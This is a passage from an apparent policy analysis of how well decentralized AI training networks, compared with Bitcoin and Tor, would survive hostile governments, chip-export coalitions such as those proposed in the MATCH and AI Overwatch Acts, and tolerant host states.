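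American lawyers doubt how firm that power is. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing as a service fell outside export controls, and had supported a bill to give it the authority. The rule also repeals an earlier set of worldwide chip controls that BIS had never enforced. A training network might therefore outlast one administration's hostility, but its developers could hardly plan a 90-day run around that possibility.

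A government acting alone in a country with little AI hardware could remove few machines from a training network. It could still keep its own residents out, as China does with Tor.

### A coalition of chip-producing states

A coalition could control the chip supply more completely than one state could. American companies design most AI chips, but they need factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. Eastland reports that the MATCH Act, which is also due to go into the defence bill, would have the United States first negotiate with its allies over equipment sales to China and then impose controls beyond its borders. The allies would bear part of the cost, since the Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

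A third bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would more than quadruple in that time. A network confined to the excluded countries could keep training, but its share of the stock would fall by about three-quarters, before counting any gains from smuggling or Chinese-made chips. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls also concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments must agree on monitoring.

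A coalition could also require every new chip to be registered, which could let it identify the owners of most of the world's accelerators within a few years. Decentralized training looks weakest in this situation, because spreading a run over thousands of owners would not help much if they were all on one list and subject to the same ban.

Bitcoin needs no new chips, so it would easily survive a supply embargo. A joint ban on mining would be more serious, but even a tenth of the machines could restore normal service after a few months of very slow service. Tor would do worse, because the European Union and the United States have about 91% of its capacity. If both turned against it, the remaining relays could carry less than a fifth of today's traffic, and the volunteers would have to rebuild the directory authorities elsewhere.

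### A state that tolerates the network

A single friendly country helps Bitcoin most, because miners can ship their machines there, as some did after China's ban. Tor's relays can move too if the country has good links to the rest of the world, but users elsewhere would still have to get past their own censors.

For training, the friendly country must also have accelerators. Almost any country could host a run of Covenant-72B's size, which needs 20 servers with eight B200s each, or a little over $4 million in chips. A frontier run would need a site worth tens of billions of dollars, and the chips would have to come from the hostile countries themselves. The Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with import restrictions or by putting companies on its trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA.

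A country that could obtain enough chips would have little use for a decentralized network, because it could train at full speed in one data centre. The model would then depend on that one government staying friendly.
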